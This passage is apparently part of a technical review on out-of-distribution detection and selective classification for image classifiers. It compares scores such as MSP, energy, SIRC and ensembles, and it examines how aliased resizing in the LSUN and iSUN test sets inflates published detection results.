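Dadalto and colleagues judged Fisher's method by how well it separates ID from OOD images. But a user who acts on a classifier's answers wants to accept only correct ones. The system should therefore reject both OOD images, which have no correct answer among the training classes, and ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

The task here is to separate correctly classified ID images from both misclassified ID images and OOD images, whereas OOD detection separates all ID images from OOD images. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this task selective classification with OOD data. Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, call it unknown detection.

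MI is meant to tell ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. That distinction matters much less here, because the system should reject both if the classifier is likely to be wrong. Jaeger and colleagues also could not confirm the distinction in practice. With MC dropout, average entropy was generally better than MI at detecting wrong answers on ID test sets, as the theory predicts, but MI was not better on new classes.

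### Selective risk

Let α be the share of ID inputs among everything the system receives, so that 1 − α is the share of OOD inputs. An accepted input costs nothing if it is ID and correctly classified, β if it is ID and misclassified, and 1 − β if it is OOD. The *selective risk* is the average cost of the accepted inputs:

R = [β × (accepted ID errors) + (1 − β) × (accepted OOD inputs)] / (all accepted inputs).

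Suppose a system receives 500 ID and 500 OOD images, and its classifier gets 420 of the ID images right. Detectors A and B both accept 400 of those 420. A also accepts 20 misclassified ID images and 80 OOD images, while B accepts 50 misclassified ID images and 40 OOD images. B is the better OOD detector because it accepts more of the ID images (90% vs. 84%) and fewer of the OOD images (8% vs. 16%).

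With β = 0.5, the risk is 10.0% for A and 9.2% for B, so B is better. If a wrong answer on an ID image counts four times as much as accepting an OOD image (β = 0.8), the risks are 6.4% and 9.8%, and A is better. A is also better if β stays at 0.5 but OOD images are ten times rarer, when the risks are 3.3% and 5.9%. Users can choose β to suit their application, but they can't control α and usually know little about it.

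### How a better OOD detector can do worse

Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in real scores. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200 and used iNaturalist photographs as OOD images. Energy was better than MSP at ordinary OOD detection. They then set each score's threshold to accept 95% of the *correctly classified* ID images. Energy and MSP accepted nearly the same share of the iNaturalist photographs (31.7% and 33.2%), but energy accepted 69.8% of the misclassified ID images, against 52.1% for MSP. Most of energy's advantage in ordinary OOD detection had come from scoring the network's mistakes more like its correct answers.

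The usual FPR@95 favors detectors that give misclassified ID images high scores. The networks misclassified 19% of ID images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of all ID images must accept at least 74% of the mistakes. MSP gives many mistakes low scores, so its threshold must drop far enough to include them, which also lets in OOD images. Energy gives the mistakes higher scores, so its threshold can stay higher.

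Changing how the threshold is set can reverse the ranking of two scores. In the earlier ensemble experiments, which used the same architecture and ID classes, a single network accepted 59% of iNaturalist images with entropy and 46% with energy. When the threshold depends only on correct answers, the figures are 28% for entropy and 32% for energy.

Xia and Bouganis expected softmax scores to be best at catching ID mistakes, because training fits the softmax output to the probability of each class. Scores that use other information deviate from that estimate. AUROC for separating correct from incorrect ID answers was 90.4% for MSP, 82.1% for energy and 80.6% for ViM. The ViM residual, which ignores the classifier's output, was no better than chance on its own.

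### The best possible rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the rule that an ideal system would follow. They also put a cost on rejecting an ID input, c_in, without which the system could simply reject everything. Accepting an OOD input costs c_out, and accepting a misclassified ID input costs 1 − c_in − c_out. Let m(x) be the true probability of the most likely class if x is ID. The system should reject x when accepting it has the higher expected cost:

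(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − m(x)) + c_out × p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x) > c_in.

If there is no penalty for accepting OOD inputs, the decision to reject depends only on m(x). This is Chow's rule from 1970, the theoretical basis for putting a threshold on MSP. The decision depends only on the density ratio if there is instead no penalty for accepting misclassified ID inputs.

In these examples, c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.3. The system accepts a clear photograph of a cat with m = 0.98 and a density ratio of 0.01, because the left side is 0.013. It rejects a photograph of a cat beside a dog with m = 0.5, because the first term alone is 0.25. It also rejects a photograph of an aeroplane with m = 0.98 and a ratio of 10. An odd-looking picture with m = 0.7 and a ratio of 0.3 scores 0.15 + 0.09 = 0.24, so the system rejects it even though neither term alone exceeds the threshold of 0.2.

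MSP can fail badly because a classifier assigns probability only to its training classes. Suppose a blurred picture has a 90% chance of showing an aeroplane, 9% a cat and 1% a dog. A cat-and-dog classifier leaves out the aeroplane and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 100%, so it gives "cat" a probability of 90%. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases no fixed threshold on MSP reproduces the ideal decisions.

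Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, reach a related result by treating all wrong predictions as one group. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical theorem about choosing between two hypotheses, shows that the best score is the likelihood ratio

p(x | correct prediction) / p(x | wrong prediction).

Among all rules that reject the same share of correct predictions, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong ones. MSP ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio if MSP equals the true probability that the prediction is correct.

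In principle, one score is enough to combine the two results. Let m(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer is right if x is ID, and let r(x) be the odds that x is OOD rather than ID. The probability that the answer is right is then m(x) / (1 + r(x)), and ranking by this number is ideal if both kinds of error are equally bad. An aeroplane with m = 0.98 and odds of 10 to 1 that it is OOD scores only 9%. A practical system has to replace r(x) with a detector's score, because r(x) depends on what the OOD inputs look like and how common they are.

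Heng and Soh estimate the likelihood ratio from training images. They measure how close an input's features lie to those of correctly classified images, subtract how close they lie to those of misclassified images, and add a logit-based score. They concentrate on covariate shift, and report that their scores consistently beat existing ones. The method has a weaker basis for new classes, because an image from a new class, such as an aeroplane, need not resemble the images that the classifier gets wrong, such as cats it mistakes for dogs.

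### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) to improve OOD detection without losing the softmax score's ability to catch ID mistakes. The main score S₁ is MSP or negative entropy. The second score S₂ comes from the features, and is either the sum of their absolute values or the negative of the ViM residual. SIRC combines them as

C = −(S₁max − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b[S₂ − a])),

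where S₁max is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for MSP. The constant a is three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on ID data, and b is one divided by that standard deviation. Choosing them takes no OOD examples.

Suppose an image has an MSP of 0.9. If S₂ is at its ID mean, the exponent is −3 and C = −0.1 × 1.05, or about −0.105. Raising S₂ further can lift C only to −0.1. If S₂ is five standard deviations below the mean, the exponent is 2 and C = −0.1 × 8.39, or about −0.84. An image with S₂ at the mean would need an MSP of 0.20 to score that low.

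A threshold on C therefore acts as a threshold on MSP that rises when the features look unusual. With the threshold on C set at −0.2, the system requires an MSP of 0.81 when S₂ is at its mean, 0.90 when it is three standard deviations below, and 0.98 when it is five below. As S₂ rises above its mean, the required MSP levels off at 0.80.

A weighted sum, S₁ + cS₂, has no such limit. If its weight and threshold are chosen to match SIRC when S₂ is at its mean and five standard deviations below it, the sum accepts an MSP of 0.74 when S₂ is two standard deviations above the mean. This lets in more ID mistakes, because S₂ is almost unrelated to whether the predicted class is right. A product, S₁ × S₂, also depends on where the scale of S₂ starts. An image with scores of 0.9 and 1 ranks below one with 0.6 and 2, but adding 100 to every S₂ reverses the order. SIRC is unaffected because its parameter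 a shifts with the mean of S₂.

The table gives the percentage of each group that a ResNet-50 accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified ID images. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Score | ID mistakes | Nine OOD sets, mean | Similar ImageNet classes | Textures | Generated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 36.6 | 56.8 |
| Entropy | 54.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 51.6 |
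| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 22.5 | 29.1 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| SIRC, entropy with residual | 54.0 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 15.7 | 4.9 |

SIRC caught as many ID mistakes as entropy alone and accepted fewer OOD images on average, but nearly two thirds of that improvement came from the noise set. Over the other eight sets, the mean share of OOD images accepted fell only from 36.6% to 33.2%, and on similar ImageNet classes SIRC did no better than entropy.

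SIRC's more dependable advantage is that a poor second score does little harm. The residual alone accepted 97% of iNaturalist images, and entropy alone accepted 28.0%. SIRC, combining the two, accepted only 28.5%, while ViM, which adds the residual to energy, accepted 57.0%. When Xia and Bouganis varied α and β, SIRC with entropy and the residual improved on MSP most consistently. MSP was better only when ID mistakes dominated the risk.

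The formula can fail to reject out-of-distribution images when the classifier is confident. If MSP is exactly 1, the first factor is zero and C takes its highest possible value, however unusual the features are. The ideal rule would reject such an image if its density ratio were high enough. Narasimhan and colleagues note that the ideal rule does not have SIRC's form, so SIRC may be suboptimal.

Rounding can make the problem common. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1 once the logits differ by about 17. Jaeger and colleagues found this rounding in 82% of CIFAR-10 test images on a vision transformer. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 85.9% to 94.9%. They recommend using 64-bit arithmetic or dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax. Without either fix, a comparison may underrate MSP.

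### Approximating the ideal rule

Narasimhan and colleagues also put existing scores into the ideal rule, using MSP for m(x) and one of SIRC's two feature scores for the density ratio. On an ImageNet network, they measured risk averaged over different rejection rates, with an accepted OOD image counting three times as much as an ID mistake. Their rule with the residual had the lowest risk on five of eight OOD sets. On scenes from Places, for example, its risk was 0.191, compared with 0.211 for SIRC with the residual and 0.227 for MSP.

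With the feature sum, however, the ideal rule did worse than MSP on all eight sets, while SIRC stayed within 0.012 of MSP on each. The rule is ideal only if its inputs are accurate, and a sum of feature values is not a density ratio. SIRC has less theoretical support, but a bad second score harms it less.

A network can also learn the density ratio from OOD examples. In Narasimhan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, this method worked best on five of seven OOD sets when the training mixture included images from the OOD set being tested. When the OOD training images came from a different source, one of the two rules that used only ID data did better in seven of ten comparisons.

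*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) applies a similar idea to text. It trains a language model on toxicity data and on synthetic examples of a third class, OOD. For one difficult pair of toxicity datasets, rejecting 20% of all inputs removed 60% of the OOD texts. DICE, a score that ignores the network's less important weights, removed 34% at the same rejection rate. DICE had no OOD examples to learn from, so the comparison partly measures the value of the synthetic data.

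### Ensembles against dedicated detectors

Kim and colleagues compared ten methods with MSP. Their CIFAR benchmark trained on 40 classes of CIFAR-100, two from each of its 20 groups of related classes, and used the other 60 as near-OOD images. The far-OOD images were house numbers, textures, Gaussian noise and a repaired version of LSUN. Their larger benchmark used ImageNet-200, with 200 similar ImageNet classes as near-OOD images and pictures of food, objects and scenes as far-OOD images.

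They measured the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), the average risk as the share of accepted inputs rises from 0 to 100%. Every ID mistake and every accepted OOD image counts as a loss of 1. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better) and classification accuracy as a percentage.

| Method | CIFAR, AURC | CIFAR, accuracy | ImageNet, AURC | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
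| Deep ensemble, five networks | 732 | 79.5 | 570 | 84.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 740 | 72.9 | 576 | 83.2 |
| Energy, trained with outliers | 762 | 68.9 | 625 | 80.8 |
| MSP | 773 | 74.4 | 586 | 81.1 |
| MC dropout | 792 | 76.0 | 585 | 81.1 |
| ReAct | 802 | 74.4 | 618 | 81.1 |
| ODIN | 802 | 74.4 | 590 | 81.1 |

The ensemble ranked first on both benchmarks. ODIN and ReAct did worse than MSP on both, although ODIN's difference from MSP on ImageNet was within the variation between training runs. Energy did worst on ImageNet. The ensemble's score was the highest probability in its averaged prediction. Kim and colleagues found that the variance between members, a measure of disagreement, worked less well.

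Part of the ensemble's lead comes from classifying better rather than from recognising its errors. A perfect score would accept every correct answer before anything else. If correct answers make up a share p of all test inputs, the lowest possible AURC is

1 − p + p ln p.

If AURC is computed over all the test images together, the ensemble's higher accuracy lowers this limit by 14 points on CIFAR and 12 on ImageNet. The ensemble improved on MSP by 41 points on CIFAR and 16 on ImageNet, so higher accuracy could explain most of the ImageNet gain.

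Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC because it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and improving either means fewer errors for users. On CIFAR, ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict whether the classifier is right, ranked right answers above wrong ones better than MC dropout did. But dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) AURC.

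In Xia and Bouganis's cascade experiments, two-member ensembles also reduced selective risk more reliably than larger single networks did. The ensembles seemed to help more with separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images than with catching ID mistakes.

Jaeger and colleagues found dedicated detectors useful in a narrow range of cases. Maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance did best on far-OOD images, but their lead mostly disappeared on near-OOD images. Softmax scores did much better on corrupted images and on unfamiliar subtypes of known classes. When testing on new classes, they left out misclassified ID images, so MSP's ability to catch those errors didn't count towards its result.

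### Two scores with two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) use a system that accepts an input only if its detector score and its MSP each pass a separate threshold. They compared this rule with single-score rules on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using AURC on mixtures of ID and OOD images.

A score that performs very poorly on its own could still be the best one to combine with MSP. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, AURC was 368 for MSP and 549 for Gram, which detects unusual correlations between activations. Combining the two lowered AURC to 313, the lowest of any pair. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance to MSP lowered AURC from 98 to 77 for far-OOD images and from 241 to 226 for near-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, MSP had an AURC of 202, and adding a second score lowered it by at most 6 points.

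SIRC's results were mixed in the same tests. With MSP and the residual, it lowered AURC on CIFAR-100 from 203 to 199 for near-OOD images and from 368 to 355 for far-OOD images. On ImageNet, with the vision transformer DeiT-B as the classifier, it did slightly worse than MSP on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

The two-threshold figures are optimistic because the measure uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds for each level of coverage. The pair can never look worse than either score alone, since a low enough threshold on one score turns that score off. Users have no sample of future OOD inputs, so they cannot choose thresholds this way. As Xia and Bouganis point out in the cascade paper, a user can set a threshold to accept a chosen share of ID inputs, but not to reach a chosen risk on the mixture of ID and OOD inputs.

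To test how well thresholds transfer, Li, Sha and colleagues chose them with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and then used handwritten digits instead. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are correctly classified with the share of ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. F1 was 24.4 for MSP, 24.9 for ReAct and 26.0 for the pair. With the best thresholds for the digits, the pair would have reached 31.9. Combining the scores therefore raised F1 by 1.1 points over ReAct alone, less than the 5.9 points lost to unsuitable thresholds.

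Better training lowered AURC on near-OOD images more than adding a second score did. SURE+, a training recipe from Li, Sha and colleagues, mixes and distorts training images, favours solutions that small changes to the weights barely affect, and averages the weights over training. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, it lowered near-OOD AURC from 202 to 173. Adding ReAct as a second score lowered it only to 169.

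## LSUN and iSUN as test sets

Many tests of OOD detectors for CIFAR classifiers use LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scene photographs built for other purposes. Fisher Yu and colleagues released LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) in 2015 for scene recognition research. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as millions of high-resolution images of places such as classrooms, churches and bridges. Pingmei Xu and colleagues released iSUN, also in 2015, for saliency prediction, which means predicting which parts of a picture people look at. They took photographs from the SUN scene database and recorded viewers' eye movements with webcams.

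A scene such as an empty classroom belongs to none of CIFAR-10's classes, which are animals and vehicles, so LSUN and iSUN seem a sensible choice of OOD data. But their photographs are far larger than CIFAR images, and the method used to shrink them can affect detection results more than their content does.

### Three small versions

CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so Liang and colleagues reduced the scene images to that size before testing ODIN on them. They made two versions of LSUN's test set, which has 10,000 images of ten kinds of scene. For *LSUN cropped*, they cut one random patch from each image, and for *LSUN resized* (LSUN-R), they shrank each whole image. They also shrank all 8,925 iSUN images. They released the resized LSUN images.

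A crop from a photo of a classroom may contain only a piece of wall, while a shrunken copy of the photo keeps the layout of the room. Liang and colleagues measured how far each test set is from CIFAR-100, using a statistic that compares the similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets. The cropped sets tended to be further away, which they attributed to crops containing only local detail.

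ODIN's results on a CIFAR-100 network fit this explanation. FPR@95 was 17.6% on the crops, 44.0% on LSUN-R and 49.5% on iSUN. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture, however, the crops were harder to detect than the whole scenes, with an FPR@95 of 8.7%, compared with 3.8% on LSUN-R and 6.3% on iSUN.

### How careless shrinking leaves a trace

Shrinking a photograph from 256 by 256 pixels to 32 by 32 reduces each block of 64 pixels to one. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest. If the block shows leaves, that pixel may be a bright leaf edge or a dark gap, and the next block may give the opposite. The small image then has speckles and patterns that were not in the scene. This effect, in which detail too fine for the small image reappears as something coarser, is called *aliasing*.

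Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, explain that the standard remedy is to blur the image before sampling it. The blur must be wider the more the image shrinks, because a smaller image can hold less detail. The Pillow image library widens its filters this way, but the default resizing functions that Parmar and colleagues tested in OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch kept the filter width fixed. Fixed-width linear interpolation uses at most the four nearest pixels, so in the example at least 60 of the 64 pixels in each block have no effect.

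Suppose fine texture makes the original pixels vary independently around the same average, with variance v. A proper average of 64 pixels has variance v/64, so the expected squared difference between two neighbouring output pixels is 2v/64. If each output pixel is a single original pixel, the expected squared difference is 2v, which is 64 times as large. If each is the average of four pixels, it is 16 times as large as with the proper average. Real textures are smoother, so the true ratios are lower, but the differences are still larger than with proper averaging.

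An aliased scene therefore differs from a CIFAR photograph in both content and roughness. A detector that responds only to roughness can reject the image without using any information about the scene. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) reports that linear interpolation, which earlier papers often used, caused severe aliasing and made the images easy to detect. For its own test sets, the paper used Lanczos interpolation, a more elaborate filter.

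### Detection from pixel statistics

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, tested how well a detector could perform with almost no information, and none about classes, objects or shapes. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, and scored each image by its likelihood under this model.

The metric was *average precision*, which is the mean of precision over the whole range as the threshold loosens and the detector flags more images. Precision is the share of flagged images that are truly OOD. A random score has an average precision about equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is roughly 50% when the in-distribution and OOD sets each have 10,000 images. The mixture reached 99.8% on LSUN-R and 99.2% on iSUN.

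Aliasing probably contributes to this, because keeping single pixels preserves very dark and very bright values that averaging would soften. But Ahmed and Courville did not isolate the cause, and scenes may also differ from CIFAR photographs in colour. The mixture also reached 96.8% on small crops of Tiny ImageNet, but this does not establish the cause either, because Kim and colleagues found resizing noise in Tiny ImageNet itself.

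On LSUN cropped, the mixture reached only 58.1%. Most of these crops are patches of uniform colour and texture. Their pixel values lie near the middle of the CIFAR range and vary little, so the model gives them a high likelihood even though they look nothing like CIFAR images. A different trivial score, the total edge strength in each image, did much better, with an average precision of about 87.5%, because the crops have so few edges.

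Ahmed and Courville then tested the mixture on images from a single collection, treating each CIFAR-10 class in turn as unknown and the other nine as ID. Average precision was 11.2%, close to the roughly 10% expected from random scores when one class in ten is unknown. The mixture had detected differences between collections, which were absent when all the images came from CIFAR-10.

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, measured roughness directly. They computed the *total variation* of an image, which is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

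TV(x) = Σ over neighbouring pixels i, j of (x_i − x_j)².

Their smoothness score is the distance between an image's total variation and the average for the training images. With a minus sign, it becomes a confidence score:

s(x) = −|TV(x) − average TV of the training images|.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN-R, 90.5% on a resized ImageNet set that Liang and colleagues also released, and 52.1%, close to chance, on CIFAR-100. It also reached 85.9% on images of house numbers, so a high value does not always indicate a resizing fault, because some collections are naturally rougher or smoother than CIFAR.

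Tack and colleagues removed the fault by building a new set, LSUN-FIX, with a corrected resizing operation. It contains 1,000 images from each of ten LSUN classes. The smoothness score fell to 44.1%, just below chance, which means the LSUN-FIX images were slightly closer to CIFAR-10's average roughness than CIFAR-10's own test images were.

### The same detectors after repair

Tack and colleagues tested several learned detectors on both sets. Some are trained without class labels. Rotation prediction, for example, trains a network to recognise how far an image has been turned, which it should do less well on unfamiliar images. CSI, their own method, trains a network to distinguish each image from other images and from rotated copies of itself. The other detectors apply MSP to classifiers trained with labels. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROC percentages.

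| Detector | LSUN-R | LSUN-FIX | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7 | 44.1 | −51.6 |
| Rotation prediction | 89.2 | 77.7 | −11.5 |
| Rotation and translation prediction | 92.8 | 81.6 | −11.2 |
| CSI, without labels | 97.5 | 90.3 | −7.2 |
| MSP, standard classifier | 90.7 | 87.5 | −3.2 |
| MSP, CSI training with labels | 96.3 | 92.1 | −4.2 |

Every detector did worse on LSUN-FIX, the repaired set, than on LSUN-R, but by different amounts. Predicting rotations and translations beat the MSP of a standard classifier by two points on LSUN-R but trailed it by six on LSUN-FIX. The smoothness score beat both on LSUN-R, where only the CSI networks did better.

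The comparison changes the photographs as well as the resizing, because Tack and colleagues drew LSUN-FIX from LSUN's training set, while LSUN-R comes from its test set. Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, removed this problem by shrinking the same 10,000 LSUN test images in four ways. One method kept a single original pixel for each output pixel. The other three used Pillow's bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters, which average over a suitably wide area.

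They compared MSP, energy, the correlation-based Gram score and their own method, AMP. AMP gives the network a random training image, called an anchor, together with the difference between the anchor and the test image. The predictions vary with the anchor, and their spread sets a separate temperature for each test image. AMP then computes its score from the rescaled logits, so it combines disagreement between predictions with a logit-based score. The table gives FPR@95 as a percentage for ResNet-34 networks.

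| ID data | Score | Single pixel | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gram | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 69.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 52.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gram | 38.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
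| CIFAR-100 | AMP | 51.1 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 71.8 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the Gram score detected almost every scene when the images were aliased, but with bicubic shrinking it missed about half of them and did slightly worse than MSP. The photographs, network and score were the same in both cases, so the resizing caused the change. The three careful filters gave similar results, which suggests that the choice of filter matters much less than whether it widens.

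The effect of resizing on energy's lead over MSP depended on the ID data. On CIFAR-10, energy beat MSP by about 13 points with every kind of resizing. On CIFAR-100, it led by nearly 17 points on the aliased images, but trailed by five points with the bilinear filter and led by less than three with the other two. Its AUROC was clearly higher than MSP's on the aliased images but lower with all three filters.

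Anirudh and Thiagarajan consider the single-pixel version closest to LSUN-R. It may still overstate the fault in LSUN-R, because fixed-width linear interpolation averages a few pixels and causes somewhat less speckle. The experiment shows how much resizing can change a result, but the exact error in older LSUN-R results is still uncertain.

Kim and colleagues concluded that published results on LSUN greatly overestimate performance. Their most striking example is Mahalanobis distance. The literature reported an AUROC of 98.2% for it with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and LSUN as the OOD data, but it reached 51.8% in their test on LSUN-FIX, and they dropped it from the rest of their comparison. The fall is too large for resizing alone to explain, and they had also changed the ID data by training on only 40 of CIFAR-100's classes.

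ODIN's gain over MSP was also smaller on LSUN-FIX than on LSUN-R, though similar reservations apply. On LSUN-R, Liang and colleagues reported that ODIN raised AUROC over MSP by 21 points on one CIFAR-100 network and by 12 on another. On LSUN-FIX, Kim and colleagues found a gain of less than two points, from 70.5% to 72.4%. MSP's AUROC was about the same in both papers, so the gain shrank almost entirely because ODIN's AUROC was lower. Part of that drop may be due to tuning, because Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on images from each test set and Kim and colleagues did not.

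### What each version can support

A good result on LSUN-R shows that a detector can separate CIFAR photographs from aliased pictures of scenes, but the detector may still fail to reject the same scenes after careful resizing, as the Gram score clearly does. A bad result is easier to interpret. On Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks, MSP accepted more than 80% of LSUN-R images, so those classifiers were often confident about images that differed from their training data in both content and texture.

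The evidence about iSUN is less direct, because neither Tack and colleagues nor Anirudh and Thiagarajan tested a repaired version. But Liang and colleagues shrank iSUN to the same size, and the mixture of three Gaussians detected it almost perfectly. Learned detectors also perform similarly on the two sets. In another of Anirudh and Thiagarajan's experiments, the FPR@95 of each of four scores on wide ResNets differed by at most about six points between iSUN and LSUN-R. Good results on both sets should therefore count as roughly one result.

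Liang and colleagues cut the LSUN cropped patches out of full-size images, so the patches have no aliasing from shrinking to 32 by 32, but they are too plain. In the same wide-ResNet experiment, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set, the energy score accepted only 8.3% of the crops, against 27.6% of LSUN-R images. A good result on LSUN cropped is evidence that a detector rejects flat patches of colour and texture, but weak evidence about scenes, because most of the crops no longer show one.

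LSUN-FIX is the best of these sets for testing whether a CIFAR classifier's detector rejects scenes, because roughness no longer separates the scenes from the CIFAR images. But even careful resizing can leave a trace. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) reports an experiment in which networks had to identify which collection an image came from. The researchers shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size and subtracted the result from the original, leaving only what the resizing had changed. A ConvNeXt V2 network identified the collection 88.5% of the time from these differences, compared with 84.2% from the normal images. Two other architectures were also more accurate on the differences.

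Unlike an ordinary OOD detector, these networks had labelled training images from every collection. Outlier exposure is closer to their situation because it trains on example outliers. Kim and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet images as outliers and resized them with the same operation as LSUN-FIX. Outlier exposure raised AUROC on LSUN-FIX from 70.5% to 86.9%, but the network may have learned something about unfamiliar content, about the resizing, or both. Outlier exposure also raised AUROC on house numbers from 74.9% to 96.1%. Those images were not resized this way, so traces of resizing cannot explain all of the benefit. On the unused CIFAR-100 classes, which come from the same collection as the ID images, outlier exposure gave no improvement.

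LSUN-FIX, Tack and colleagues' version of LSUN, also keeps any problems in the photographs themselves. CIFAR-100 and LSUN both have a bridge class, so up to a tenth of LSUN-FIX may be mislabelled as OOD for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Kim and colleagues, however, report no overlap between the two datasets.

### How the artefact can mislead a combination

A resizing artefact in LSUN-R can make a worthless second score look valuable if the combined detector is tested only on that dataset. One example is an equal-weight sum of the smoothness score and the MSP of Tack and colleagues' standard classifier. If the two scores are uncorrelated and follow bell curves, as in the earlier model of two combined scores, the sum would raise AUROC on LSUN-R from 90.7% for MSP alone to about 98%. On LSUN-FIX, it would lower AUROC from 87.5% to about 76%.

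The artefact can also hide a real gain from combining scores. On Anirudh and Thiagarajan's aliased images, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the Gram score had an AUROC of 99.2% and MSP had 94.0%. If their correlation were 0.5, the sum would reach 98.9%, and adding MSP would seem slightly harmful. On the bicubic images, the Gram score had 90.6% and MSP had 92.2%, and with the same correlation the sum would reach 94.3%, better than either. Learning the weights from aliased images would not help, because the Gram score would receive most of the weight even though MSP is stronger on the bicubic images.

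These figures come from a simplified model, but AMP provides a measured example. On CIFAR-100, AMP's FPR@95 was only 1.3 points lower than energy's on the aliased images. With the three careful filters, it was between 9 and 10 points lower. Someone testing only on the aliased images could have concluded that AMP's use of disagreement added almost nothing. But the two scores came from differently trained networks, so the difference is not purely a gain from combining.

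In these experiments, the artefact mostly favoured detectors that do not rely on a classifier's confidence. Repairing LSUN lowered AUROC by over 11 points for rotation prediction and by about three for the standard classifier's MSP. The Gram score gained far more from aliasing on CIFAR-10 than MSP or energy did, probably because it uses many layers, including early ones that respond to edges and fine texture. Layer ensembles of Mahalanobis distance also use early layers, so the artefact may inflate their results too.

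The artefact's effect on ensembles and MC dropout is much less clear. Kim and colleagues tested both on LSUN-FIX, where AUROC was 72.6% for a deep ensemble and 68.5% for MC dropout, compared with 70.5% for MSP. Neither uncertainty method helped much on these repaired scenes. The same networks were not run on LSUN-R, so the results don't show whether aliasing would have inflated either method's AUROC.

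### Why the resized sets remain in use

Researchers have known about the fault since at least 2020, but the resized sets are still common. *Model Reprogramming Outperforms Fine-tuning on Out-of-distribution Data in Text-Image Encoders* (2024) uses all 10,000 LSUN-R images and all 8,925 iSUN images as two of its four OOD sets for CIFAR-10. Lee, Yang and colleagues use resized LSUN and iSUN as two of five OOD sets for CIFAR-100, and say they chose the resized iSUN to follow prior work.

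The choice of test sets still matters for DART, the method of Lee, Yang and colleagues, because it can use any consistent difference between the ID and OOD images, including a difference in resizing. DART takes a stream of unlabelled test images, sorts them into two provisional groups and tracks the direction in feature space that separates the groups. It does this at several layers and averages the results. Whether it used differences in resizing here is unknown, but two features of the experiments limit the concern. In the main tests, Lee, Yang and colleagues applied blur, noise and other corruptions to both the ID and OOD images, which may hide fine speckle. DART also improved on the other detectors on ImageNet, where the OOD sets did not include LSUN or iSUN.

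The best reason to keep the resized sets is that a new detector's result on LSUN-R can be compared with ODIN's without rerunning old methods on new images. But the fault in the resized images also affects this comparison, and the repaired results above show that fixing it can change the order of two methods. The images may also differ between papers. Lee, Yang and colleagues give iSUN about 6,000 images, while Liang and colleagues had 8,925, and papers that do their own resizing use different filters.

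Convenience is a weak reason to keep using LSUN-R. Its 10,000 images take up only about 31 megabytes uncompressed, but LSUN-FIX is just as small, and Tack and colleagues released both its images and the code that makes them. The main work in switching is rerunning older detectors, which takes only one more pass over the test images for methods that work on an existing network.

Averaging over test sets makes the problem harder to see. In Anirudh and Thiagarajan's wide-ResNet experiment, three of the six OOD sets were LSUN-R, LSUN cropped and iSUN. On CIFAR-10, replacing MSP with energy lowered FPR@95 by an average of 23 points on those three sets, but by only 13 points on house numbers, textures and Places. The average over all six sets therefore overstates the improvement a user could expect on the last three. Aliasing is probably not the main cause of this gap, because energy's lead on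 CIFAR-10 hardly changed with the resizing method.

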